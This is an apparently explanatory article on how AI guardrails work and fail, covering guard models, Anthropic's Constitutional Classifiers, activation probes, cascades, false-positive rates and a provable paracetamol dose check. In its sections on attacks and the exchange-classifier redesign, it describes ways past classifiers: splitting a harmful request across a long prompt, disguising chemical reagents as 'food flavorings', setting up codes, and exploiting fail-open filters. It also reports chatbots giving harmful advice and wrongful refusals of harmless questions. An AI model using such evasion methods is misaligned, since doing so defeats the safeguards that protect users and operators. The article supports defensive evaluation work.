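# Output-level constraint layers against harmful AI recommendations: how they work and where they fail

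## What an output-level constraint layer is

An output-level constraint layer is a component that checks an AI model's recommendations before they reach the recipient and blocks any that fall in a forbidden class. It may be a fixed rule, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text). AI companies put these layers around their own chat assistants, and cloud providers sell them to other firms as "guardrails" or "content filters".

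### One question on its way through a system

A Reddit user asked whether it is all right to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 questions of this sort to eight language models in *Can I Take Another Dose?*. GPT-4o-mini approved the 2,000 mg doses. It checked them against the daily maximum of 4,000 mg but missed the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. The eight models each approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of prohibited doses.

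AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the steps in a typical commercial constraint layer. An input check first compares the user's text with policies configured by the operator (the firm running the service). If the check flags the text, the user gets a prepared message and the system discards any model output. Otherwise, the model's answer goes through a second check. If that check flags the answer, the service replaces it with a prepared message or masks part of it. If neither check flags anything, the user gets the answer unchanged.

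Whether this catches the paracetamol error depends on what the layer forbids. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four main harm categories for its Azure OpenAI service: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Self-harm covers acts meant to hurt oneself, which a person treating a headache does not intend. The question would probably pass the input check and the wrong answer the output check, so the user would read that 2,000 mg is fine. A dose rule could have caught the error if the operator had added one.

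A *recommendation* is any advice, instruction, plan or item that an AI system proposes to a user or passes to another program, such as one that controls an insulin pump. A *constraint layer* is a component outside the model's training that checks the model's outputs, often together with its inputs. The *guarded model* is the model whose outputs the layer checks. A *training-time method* is anything that changes the information stored in the model or the outputs it tends to produce. BlueDot Impact's examples are training on human preference data, training on examples of harmless behaviour, and removing harmful material from the training data.

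### The model can still produce the answer

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the arrangement down formally. The guarded model turns a prompt $P$ into an answer $R$. The layer assesses the prompt or the answer and returns either "allow" or "block", and on "block" a safe answer takes the place of $R$. For a harmful recommendation to reach the user, $R$ has to be harmful and the layer has to return "allow". In probabilities:

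$$\Pr(\text{harm delivered}) = \Pr(R \text{ harmful}) \times \Pr(\text{allow} \mid R \text{ harmful})$$

Training-time methods act on the first factor, while an output check acts only on the second. *DecipherGuard* (2025) calls these two approaches *internal* and *external* defences.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of attacks on its model from 86% to 4.4%. The layer therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The model itself was unchanged, and without the layer it would still give the harmful answer 86% of the time. The 4.4% figure makes the layer look slightly more effective than it is, because it describes a fixed set of attacks. A person who chooses the prompt will look for one that makes the model more likely to give a harmful answer and the layer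 more likely to miss it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an accident that illustrates the same point. Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack a guarded model, and one report at first looked like a complete break. In fact, the output classifier had flagged the answer, but a fault in the serving software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) of the forbidden text the model was writing. Azure's filter has a related weakness by design. Microsoft states that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the developer has to look for an error notice in the response. Neither weakness could leak harmful material from a model that had never learned it.

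A separate layer also lets an operator rewrite a rule without retraining the model and leave the capability in place for trusted users. Large developers combine the approaches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack of trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection after the conversation. Evaluations of such a system should measure how much the layer adds to a model that already refuses many requests.

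### What a layer can do when it fires

Blocking is only one of the options:

- The layer can refuse. Azure returns an error when its filter rejects the prompt.
- It can cut an answer off. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built gives a score at every token, and the stream stops once the score passes a set level.
- It can hold the answer back. In OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company describes delaying a response while it runs further checks. If they fail, the user sees none of it.
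- It can replace or edit the output, for instance by masking an email address or lowering a dose.
- It can add a warning. The medical system in *MDIA* (2026) checks drugs against the patient's condition, and where a refusal would be too strong it inserts a safety notice into the leaflet it is translating.
- It can fall back, which means sending the blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user then sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered.
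- It can flag the case for people to look at. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes human review, bans and appeals.

An operator can let a check fire much more often if it only adds warnings or passes suspicious cases to a better classifier than if it refuses outright. An unnecessary refusal deprives the reader of the whole answer, while a warning only adds a line of text.

### Limits that a program can check, and classes that turn on meaning

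Some forbidden classes of output can be defined by numerical limits. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a language model proposes insulin doses but cannot send commands to the pump. A fixed layer estimates how much insulin is still active in the body and reduces any dose that would take the patient over a personal cap. If blood glucose is already near hypoglycaemic levels and falling fast (for example, below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute), the layer sets the proposed extra dose to zero. Because the layer checks only numbers, the model's justification for a dose does not affect the result.

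Hospitals have long used limits of this kind without AI. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, examined more than 370,000 infusion starts in one intensive care unit for newborns. Staff tried 160 times to exceed a hard maximum, in some cases by a factor of 29, and the pumps forced a cancellation every time. But staff overrode 79% of the alerts for "soft" maximums, which a nurse may dismiss, and ran 11% to 16% of infusions a year in a basic mode that skips all dose limits. The hard limits also produced some false alarms. Of 20 hard stops that the researchers reviewed by hand, 5 could be attributed to nurses trying to prime the pump quickly.

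A rule can also be exact and still miss what matters. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for only 190 listed drugs. A program can check a name against a list without error, but that check doesn't detect changes in the patient's health. The list included blood thinners, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the objection that these become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. Free text can also leave out the facts a dose rule needs. The label limits for Extra Strength Tylenol are definite (1,000 mg every six hours, 3,000 mg in 24 hours), yet Kousar and colleagues marked 42 of their 230 questions as ambiguous because a decisive fact, such as the time of the last dose, was missing or the case needed clinical judgement.

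A list of words will not identify advice that encourages self-harm, because a suicide-prevention leaflet and a message urging suicide share much of their vocabulary. Sometimes even the full text is not enough, because the danger depends on who is reading it. Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and the National Eating Disorders Association promoted it to people seeking help. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Tessa gave out weight-loss advice after somebody added AI features, and the chatbot was taken down. Most readers would find such advice unremarkable, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

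Classes like this need a component that makes a judgement. It may be a *guard model*, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, or an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Many systems use both rules and judgement. *HASTE* (2026) uses fixed rules to reject explicitly prohibited operations, such as disabling protections, lets routine actions through, and sends the ambiguous remainder to a second language model. That order seems right, because an exact check is worth having wherever the class permits one, and nearly all the doubtful evidence is about classes where an exact check isn't possible.

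### Two kinds of error

A *false positive* is a harmless exchange that the layer blocks, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it lets through. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer complains that the filter blocked a French instruction to ask users whether they prefer the formal or the informal "you", and labelled it "Sexual (medium)".

Classifiers usually produce a score, and the operator picks a *threshold* above which the layer fires. Lowering it catches more harm and blocks more harmless traffic. The paracetamol and ibuprofen questions show the size of the trade. Suppose an operator used one of the tested models as a dose checker and released a dose only if the model answered "yes". Kousar and colleagues tested the models as advisers, not as checkers, but their figures give both error rates directly:

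| Model used as checker | Prohibited doses let through | Permitted doses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 14.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.0% | 78.4% |

Going down the table, the checker misses fewer prohibited doses and blocks more overall. The last two rows have similar miss rates, but GPT-5.6-terra blocks 30 percentage points fewer of the permitted doses. That improvement requires a classifier that is better at telling prohibited doses from permitted ones, not just a different threshold. We can therefore learn very little about a layer from a single error rate, since a layer that blocks everything has no false negatives.

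Widening a check can also make a system refuse harmless requests. When *MDIA* extended its drug check from writing tasks to every kind of task, the system began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug, and its benchmark score fell by 13.8 points in a 50-question trial. Even a low rate of wrongful refusals adds up in a large service. Anthropic puts the rate for its newer classifiers at 0.05% of harmless queries, which would mean 500 wrongful refusals a day for a service handling a million such queries daily.

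Some operators accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the term *safety margin* for requests that are very probably harmless but that the company still chooses to block.

### Attacks

A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. If the model has a constraint layer, the jailbreak has to defeat both the layer and the model's own training. A *universal jailbreak* is a single prompting strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they are concerned about non-experts working towards a chemical or biological weapon. A non-expert needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so one leaked reply is of little use.

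*Red-teaming* means authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure and repair it. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

The reasoning about universal jailbreaks does not apply to health advice, because one bad answer to one person can do the damage. The harm also doesn't require an attack, and the Reddit user with the paracetamol wasn't trying to attack the system.

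### Operators who cannot retrain the model

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered customers a meal planner built on OpenAI's technology. Pekic's *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste* reports that when customers typed in household items that were not groceries, the planner suggested recipes for chlorine gas and "poison bread sandwiches".

A shop in that position pays to use a model over the internet. It cannot inspect or alter the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), and it had no say in the training data. Some providers sell limited fine-tuning, but the shop cannot remove information about chlorine from the model. It can still check inputs and outputs. AWS offers its guardrails for any text or image model, and Wang and colleagues classify such layers partly by whether they can be used on closed models. In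 this case a crude rule might have been mostly enough, since a list of edible ingredients would have excluded bleach.

An operator that rents its model usually cannot use a probe, because a probe needs the model's internal activations, which outside customers normally do not get. If the operator also rents the constraint layer, the layer's behaviour can change without notice. AWS, for example, updates the models behind its filters automatically and advises customers to keep testing them.

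### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical proofs address whether any filter of a given type could catch everything, however well trained, but they hold only as far as their assumptions do. Controlled rewording tests have a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a guard model's verdict changes when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. Such a change, called a *label flip*, shows that the verdict depended on the wording. Red-team exercises measure how much effort a determined person needs to get past the layer, although a failed search does not prove that no way through exists. When a developer releases the same frontier model with and without the layer, outsiders can isolate the layer's effect. Deployed health services provide evidence about ordinary users, most of whom are not trying to attack the system. Comparisons with training-time methods address a choice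 that a developer has, unlike the supermarket, between guarding against the harmful answer and building a model that is less able or less inclined to give it.

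## How the layers work: rules, classifiers and probes

Constraint layers differ mainly in what they take as input. A word list checks single words, a guard model checks a whole message or conversation, and a probe checks numbers from inside the guarded model. Extra input can make a layer harder to evade, but processing it usually takes more computation, and much recent design work has gone into limiting that computation.

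### Word lists and fixed rules

A word list checks text for forbidden strings. It takes very little compute, and the operator can always explain why it fired. But single words are weak evidence of a text's purpose. A list containing "bomb" will block a question about bath bombs, and it will miss a request that describes an explosive without naming it, or names it in a language the list doesn't cover.

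Trained classifiers can make the same error. If sentences beginning "How to make" appear only among a classifier's unsafe training examples, it may learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. To prevent this, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), who built guard models on Alibaba's Qwen language models, generated matched pairs with opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier could not use the verb to tell them apart (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*).

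Fixed rules are still the better choice for dose caps and lists of approved drugs.

### Guard models and the policies they apply

A guard model takes a passage of text and returns a verdict. *Opir* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard with pioneering the type. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) further trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on examples labelled by Meta's red team. The red team had labelled 13,997 prompts and their responses, and the researchers used three quarters of these for training and the rest for testing. Each input to the model has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format of the verdict. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the second case by the numbers of the violated categories. The probability of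 the first word also serves as a score, so an operator can set a threshold on it.

Judging the user's message and judging the assistant's reply are separate tasks because the verdicts can differ. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning.

Inan and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on the list of categories in the input, so that an operator could change the policy by editing the list. During training they sometimes deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct verdict to "safe". The labelled data included only 89 prompts and 96 responses about suicide and self-harm.

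Most later guard models follow the same template, a language model that writes a verdict on whatever text it receives. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, compare a new guard model from the French company Mistral with ten others. These are five of the more recent models in that comparison:

| Guard model | Parameters | Input | Output | Can the operator change the policy at run time? |
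|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Text and images | Label | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Text | Label | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | Text | Reasoning and label | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | 4 billion | Text and images | Label | Yes |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Text and images | Score | Yes |

The last column shows the biggest change since 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier is never given the policy itself. It learns from thousands of examples that people labelled under the policy, and infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the rule means retraining the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies a written policy along with the text to be classified, and the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. A video-game forum could write a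 policy about posts that discuss cheating and apply it without collecting any examples.

This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that reasoning of this kind has used up to 16% of the total in some of its recent launches. The company also finds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and recommends considering one for the more complex risks.

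Shieldstral gets some of the same flexibility without the written reasoning. The operator asks a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it promotes violence. The model computes a raw score for each of the two possible answers, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and the layer turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

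The layer fires if $s$ exceeds 0.5. To make the model's answer depend on the question, Calvi and colleagues paired the same harmful text with different questions during training. A message urging somebody to set fire to a house gets a "yes" if the question is about violence and a "no" if the question is about a neighbouring category that doesn't cover the message.

They measured the result with F1, a standard score that combines *precision* (the share of flagged items that are violations) and *recall* (the share of violations that the model flags): $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. On ordinary safety benchmarks, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard tied at 84.9%. On policies unlike those in Shieldstral's training data, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Calvi and colleagues built both the test and Shieldstral, so the rival model's higher score makes the test more credible.

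Benchmark scores for guard models also depend heavily on how the benchmark defines "unsafe". Zhao and colleagues added a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. To find candidates, they trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and picked out the texts those models labelled differently. An operator can then count controversial texts as unsafe (the strict setting) or as safe (the loose setting). The 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.4% with the strict setting and 76.0% with the loose one on a benchmark called Aegis, but 68.9% with strict and 82.8% with loose on ToxicChat. Only the setting changed within each benchmark, so a gap of around 15 points between two guard models may just mean that one model's definition of "unsafe" is closer to the benchmark's. NVIDIA addressed this by making two versions of an earlier guard model,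 which *ExpGuard* (2026) lists as Defensive and Permissive.

Some researchers are moving away from guard models that write out a verdict. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, argue that generating text is an inefficient way to choose a label. Their model has 0.3 billion parameters and labels prompt safety, response safety, 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies in a single pass. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of the conversation and compares how plausible they are under each possible label. LLaDA-Guard is meant to address the tendency of existing guard models to be overconfident when they face jailbreaks and less reliable on text that differs from their training data.

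### Constitutional Classifiers, step by step

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are narrower in scope than a general guard model. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic designed them to withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

The process starts with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemical-weapons version that Sharma and colleagues describe permits listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, but forbids content about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The constitution includes permitted content to produce harmless training examples close to the boundary, which are meant to limit wrongful refusals.

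A language model without safety training then writes questions that span the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and applying known jailbreak techniques to them, and they have a model invent further attacks. They also add harmless material collected from contractors. Since most of the data derives from the constitution, the researchers can cover a new danger by adding it to the constitution and running the process again.

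The researchers train two classifiers on this material. The *input classifier* reads the whole prompt before the guarded model answers. They also train it to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier reads only the answer and could not decode one written in that code.

The *output classifier* has to judge an answer that isn't finished. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. If $y = 1$ stands for "harmful" and $t_{1:T'}$ for the first $T'$ tokens of an answer with $T$ tokens, the estimate is $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$, and training minimises

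$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label, and the sum applies it at every position in the answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the classifier close to a normal language model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

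The layer cannot resume an answer after stopping it, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far rather than the latest one. Training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable because only one token per answer affects the learning. Sharma and colleagues therefore start by training on the score at each token and gradually shift to the highest score so far.

Last, the researchers chose the thresholds by trying many pairs of values and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a public set of multi-turn chats. These limits matter because an early prototype, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. After the researchers greatly expanded the permitted half of the constitution, reset the thresholds and added more varied training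 data, a later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The 0.38 figure is rough because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up paper by Sharma and several of the same colleagues, reports two weaknesses that further testing found in the separate classifiers. Both arose because each classifier checked only one half of the conversation, when the other half would have revealed the attack. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a long, otherwise innocent prompt, which the input classifier did not flag. They could also get the guarded model to answer in disguised terms, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which the output classifier let through.

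The 2026 redesign replaces them with one exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone, then reads it together with the answer as the guarded model produces each batch of tokens. Sharma and colleagues used the existing input classifier, which worked well on full exchanges without special training. The change roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities. It also increased the layer's compute by half, because a fairly large model now had to read every answer, which a smaller one had done before.

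### A cheap check in front of an expensive one

Most traffic is obviously harmless and doesn't need a large classifier. A *cascade* runs a small classifier on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can raise frequent false alarms because each one only uses some extra computation, and the user never notices it.

Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of the two stages per exchange and $f$ the fraction that stage one passes on. The average cost is

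$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In the cascade that Sharma and colleagues built, stage one used about a third as much compute as stage two and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running stage two on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units, or 43% as much. Stage one accounts for $0.33/0.43$, or about 77%, of the cascade's compute, which matches the share in the paper.

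The paper reports an overall 5.4-fold reduction in compute relative to the single exchange classifier, mainly because newer models and better engineering cut the second-stage classifier's own compute by a factor of three. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, compared with the 2.3 that the simple calculation predicts. The difference may arise because the inputs to that calculation are round numbers and because exchanges that look suspicious may be longer than average.

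A cascade has a price in accuracy too. An exchange that stage one misses never reaches stage two, so

$$\Pr(\text{caught}) = \Pr(\text{stage one flags}) \times \Pr(\text{stage two flags} \mid \text{stage one flags})$$

for a harmful exchange. If stage one flags 90% of harmful exchanges, then even a perfect stage two leaves the system at 90%. The researchers accordingly set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their own red-teaming data.

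The formula also implies that even if stage one passed nothing on, the cascade would still use a third as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. Reducing this further would require a first stage that uses almost no compute.

### Probes

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to work out the next token and then normally has no further need of them. A probe reuses these numbers for classification, so the layer doesn't need a second language model to read the text. For the activations $\psi$ at a given token, it calculates

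$$p = \sigma(W \cdot \psi + b)$$

$W$ contains one learned weight for each activation, and $b$ is a learned constant. The weighted sum $z = W \cdot \psi + b$ is called a *logit*. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the logit to a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, 4 gives 98%, and −4 gives 2%.

For a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

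A probe scores every token, and one score above the threshold is enough to stop the answer, so even a small error rate per token adds up over a long answer. Streaming safeguards generally work this way, and *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares them, counts a text as flagged if the safeguard triggers at any point. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe wrongly fires on one harmless token in 10,000 and that these errors are independent. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has a $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%, chance of being wrongly stopped, which would make the service unusable for long answers.

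The remedy is to average. During training, the researchers replace each logit by the mean of the last $M$ logits:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They average the logits over a window of $M = 16$ tokens. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one stray token has a logit of 12, the average is −3, which gives a probability of 4.7%, and the answer continues. The stray token alone would give a probability above 99.99%. Sixteen tokens in a row with a logit of 2 average to 2, which gives 88%. A run of moderately high logits can therefore stop an answer that a single spike would not. Much longer windows worked less well, probably because they dilute short harmful passages. In deployment, the system uses an exponential moving average, which gives older tokens progressively less weight and requires storing only one number instead of the last sixteen.

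Zhao and colleagues use a simpler form of the same idea in the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, where a flag counts only if two neighbouring tokens both trigger it.

Training a probe raises another problem, which is that the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several perfectly ordinary sentences, and the same sentences may also open a harmless one. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give such openings a score near 50%. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight

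$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores. If an exchange has averaged logits of −3, −3 and 3 at three positions, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight, so the probe can score the ordinary opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm also gets nearly all the weight, so it is penalized heavily.

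Zhao and colleagues address the same problem by making the training labels more precise. They cut off an unsafe answer at each token and have several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial, and another model that reads only the truncated text also classifies it as already unsafe, they label that token as the start of the harm. This takes far more computation during training but gives the classifier a precise target.

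A probe trained this way beat the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost matched the larger second-stage one on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, but it also flagged harmless scientific questions more often. It worked best when it used activations from every layer of the model. The probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model it releases.

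### The combined system

The final design puts a probe at the first stage and an exchange classifier at the second. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.15, just on the harmless side of even odds. Including the probe's score helps because the two make different mistakes. On red-teaming data, Sharma and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers. Anthropic adds that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's visible output. This claim is plausible, but the correlation figures show only that the errors differ.

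In a month of live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. If the probe costs practically nothing, the formula for a cascade gives a total of 0.055, against 0.43 for the earlier cascade, which is a saving of about eight times. The paper reports the same factor. It also gives these figures for each design:

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
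|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new design uses far less compute, but its improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38% from the 2025 study, which used a different constitution and different thresholds. The older design refused 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Adding the probe raised refusals slightly compared with the preceding cascade.

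Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Sharma and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, including any that deserved refusal. Nobody checked each flagged exchange to see whether it was harmful. If harmful requests are rare, the two figures are close, and 0.05% is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

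Most blocks can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low, if harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and the layer catches 95 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 500 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, so only 16% of its 595 blocks are correct. At the older rate of 0.38%, it wrongly blocks about 3,800 exchanges, and only 2.4% of all blocks are correct.

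In general, if a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the layer catches a share $r$ of these, and the false-positive rate is $q$, then the share of blocks that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95 would raise precision only from 16% to about 17%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 28%. The false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.01% for half of the blocks to be correct.

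On a test set where half of the exchanges are harmful, the same layer would be right in more than 99.9% of its blocks. Benchmarks for guard models contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic does, so their precision figures do not apply to ordinary traffic. A model can also have a high F1 score despite a high false-positive rate. In one of the validation tests for Shieldstral, the final version reached an F1 of 88.7%, but the published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one in eight of the texts that did not match the question. Calvi and colleagues had chosen those texts to be near misses, and everyday chats would trigger far fewer errors. But even a false-positive rate a hundredth as high would mean more than 1,000 wrongful blocks per million exchanges.

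Whether a precision of 16% is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. If a person reviews each case, 595 cases per million exchanges is manageable. If the service suspended an account after a single block, five out of six suspensions would be of innocent users. Fallback makes an error less harmful, but the error is just as strange to the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

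### Holding text back or letting it stream

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. If a layer checks only complete answers, the user has to wait for the whole text, which takes 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second. But no text reaches the user before it is checked, and the classifier can judge the full answer. For Qwen3Guard, Zhao and colleagues found that checking token by token instead lowered F1 by about two points.

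Re-running an ordinary guard model at intervals is a poor compromise because the model rereads the answer from the beginning each time. If it runs every 32 tokens, it reads about 16,000 tokens to check a 1,000-token answer. Streaming classifiers keep their intermediate results and process only the new tokens.

They can still flag harmful text late. The same researchers had people mark the sentence in which each of 813 answers first became unsafe or controversial. The first flag fell within that sentence in 86% of cases, so the user may already have read part of it. In most of the other cases, the layer either let more harmful text through or stopped the answer too early. Detection was harder when the text included the model's written reasoning, which is less orderly than a finished answer.

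A short buffer reduces the leak. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that holds back the latest 40 tokens. If the classifier fires, the system discards the held text and has the guarded model try again, up to five times. The retries added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at the speed above. On a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a larger Qwen model rated 85.7% of the answers safe, up from 47.5% without the system. OpenAI sometimes shows users the text at once instead and runs its slow reasoning classifier alongside the conversation, so that it can intervene afterwards.

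Whether a layer should check an answer while the user is reading it or before showing it depends on how the harm is spread through the answer. Instructions for making a weapon are long, and the first two sentences are of little use without the rest, so a layer that cuts the answer off a little late still prevents most of the harm. But when a person asks whether a double dose of paracetamol is all right, the first word, "Yes", may be the whole dangerous recommendation. For questions like that, the layer has to finish checking before it shows any text. Such answers can be short, so the wait need not be long.

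## What can be proved about filters

A constraint layer can come with a mathematical guarantee if a program can compute, from the recommendation and some recorded facts, whether the recommendation is forbidden, as it can for dose limits. The impossibility theorems published since 2023 mostly concern harder cases, in which harm depends on meaning or consequences, or the filter has far less computing time than the model it guards.

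### A dose check that wording cannot affect

Take the paracetamol limits of 1,000 mg in a single dose and 4,000 mg in a day. Suppose the guarded model has to put its recommended dose in a separate numerical field, $d$, and may write any explanation, $w$, to go with it. The system also records $a$, the number of milligrams the patient has taken in the past 24 hours. The highest dose allowed at that moment is

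$$d_{\max}(a) = \min(1000,\; 4000 - a)$$

The layer releases the recommendation only if $d \le d_{\max}(a)$. A patient who has already taken 3,500 mg can get at most 500 mg more, so the layer blocks a proposed dose of 2,000 mg.

The rule doesn't use the explanation $w$, so a jailbreak might make the model propose an overdose but can't make the layer accept it. In the formula for delivered harm, $\Pr(\text{allow} \mid R \text{ harmful})$ is exactly zero for overdoses, so it doesn't matter how often the model proposes them.

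The daily limit also holds over any number of doses. If the current total $a$ is at most 4,000 mg and the next dose $d$ is at most $4000 - a$ mg, the new total $a + d$ is still at most 4,000 mg. Between doses the total can only fall, as old doses leave the 24-hour window.

All of this depends on the patient acting on the number the layer checked. If the field contains 1,000 but the explanation tells the patient to take two 1,000 mg tablets, the check passes and the patient takes 2,000 mg. The operator can prevent this by discarding the explanation and building the instruction from the field ("Take 1,000 mg now"). If the model gives its advice only as free text, another program has to extract the dose first, and the text may not state one in milligrams ("Have another couple when those wear off"). The system is then no more reliable than the extraction.

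The check can also pass an unsafe dose when the recorded data are wrong, because the proof holds only for those data. Suppose a child's limit is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight and somebody types 70 kg instead of 7 kg. The cap rises from 105 mg to 1,050 mg, and the layer will allow ten times the safe dose. The total $a$ is also wrong if the patient has taken a cold remedy containing paracetamol and nobody recorded it.

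### Shields that plan ahead

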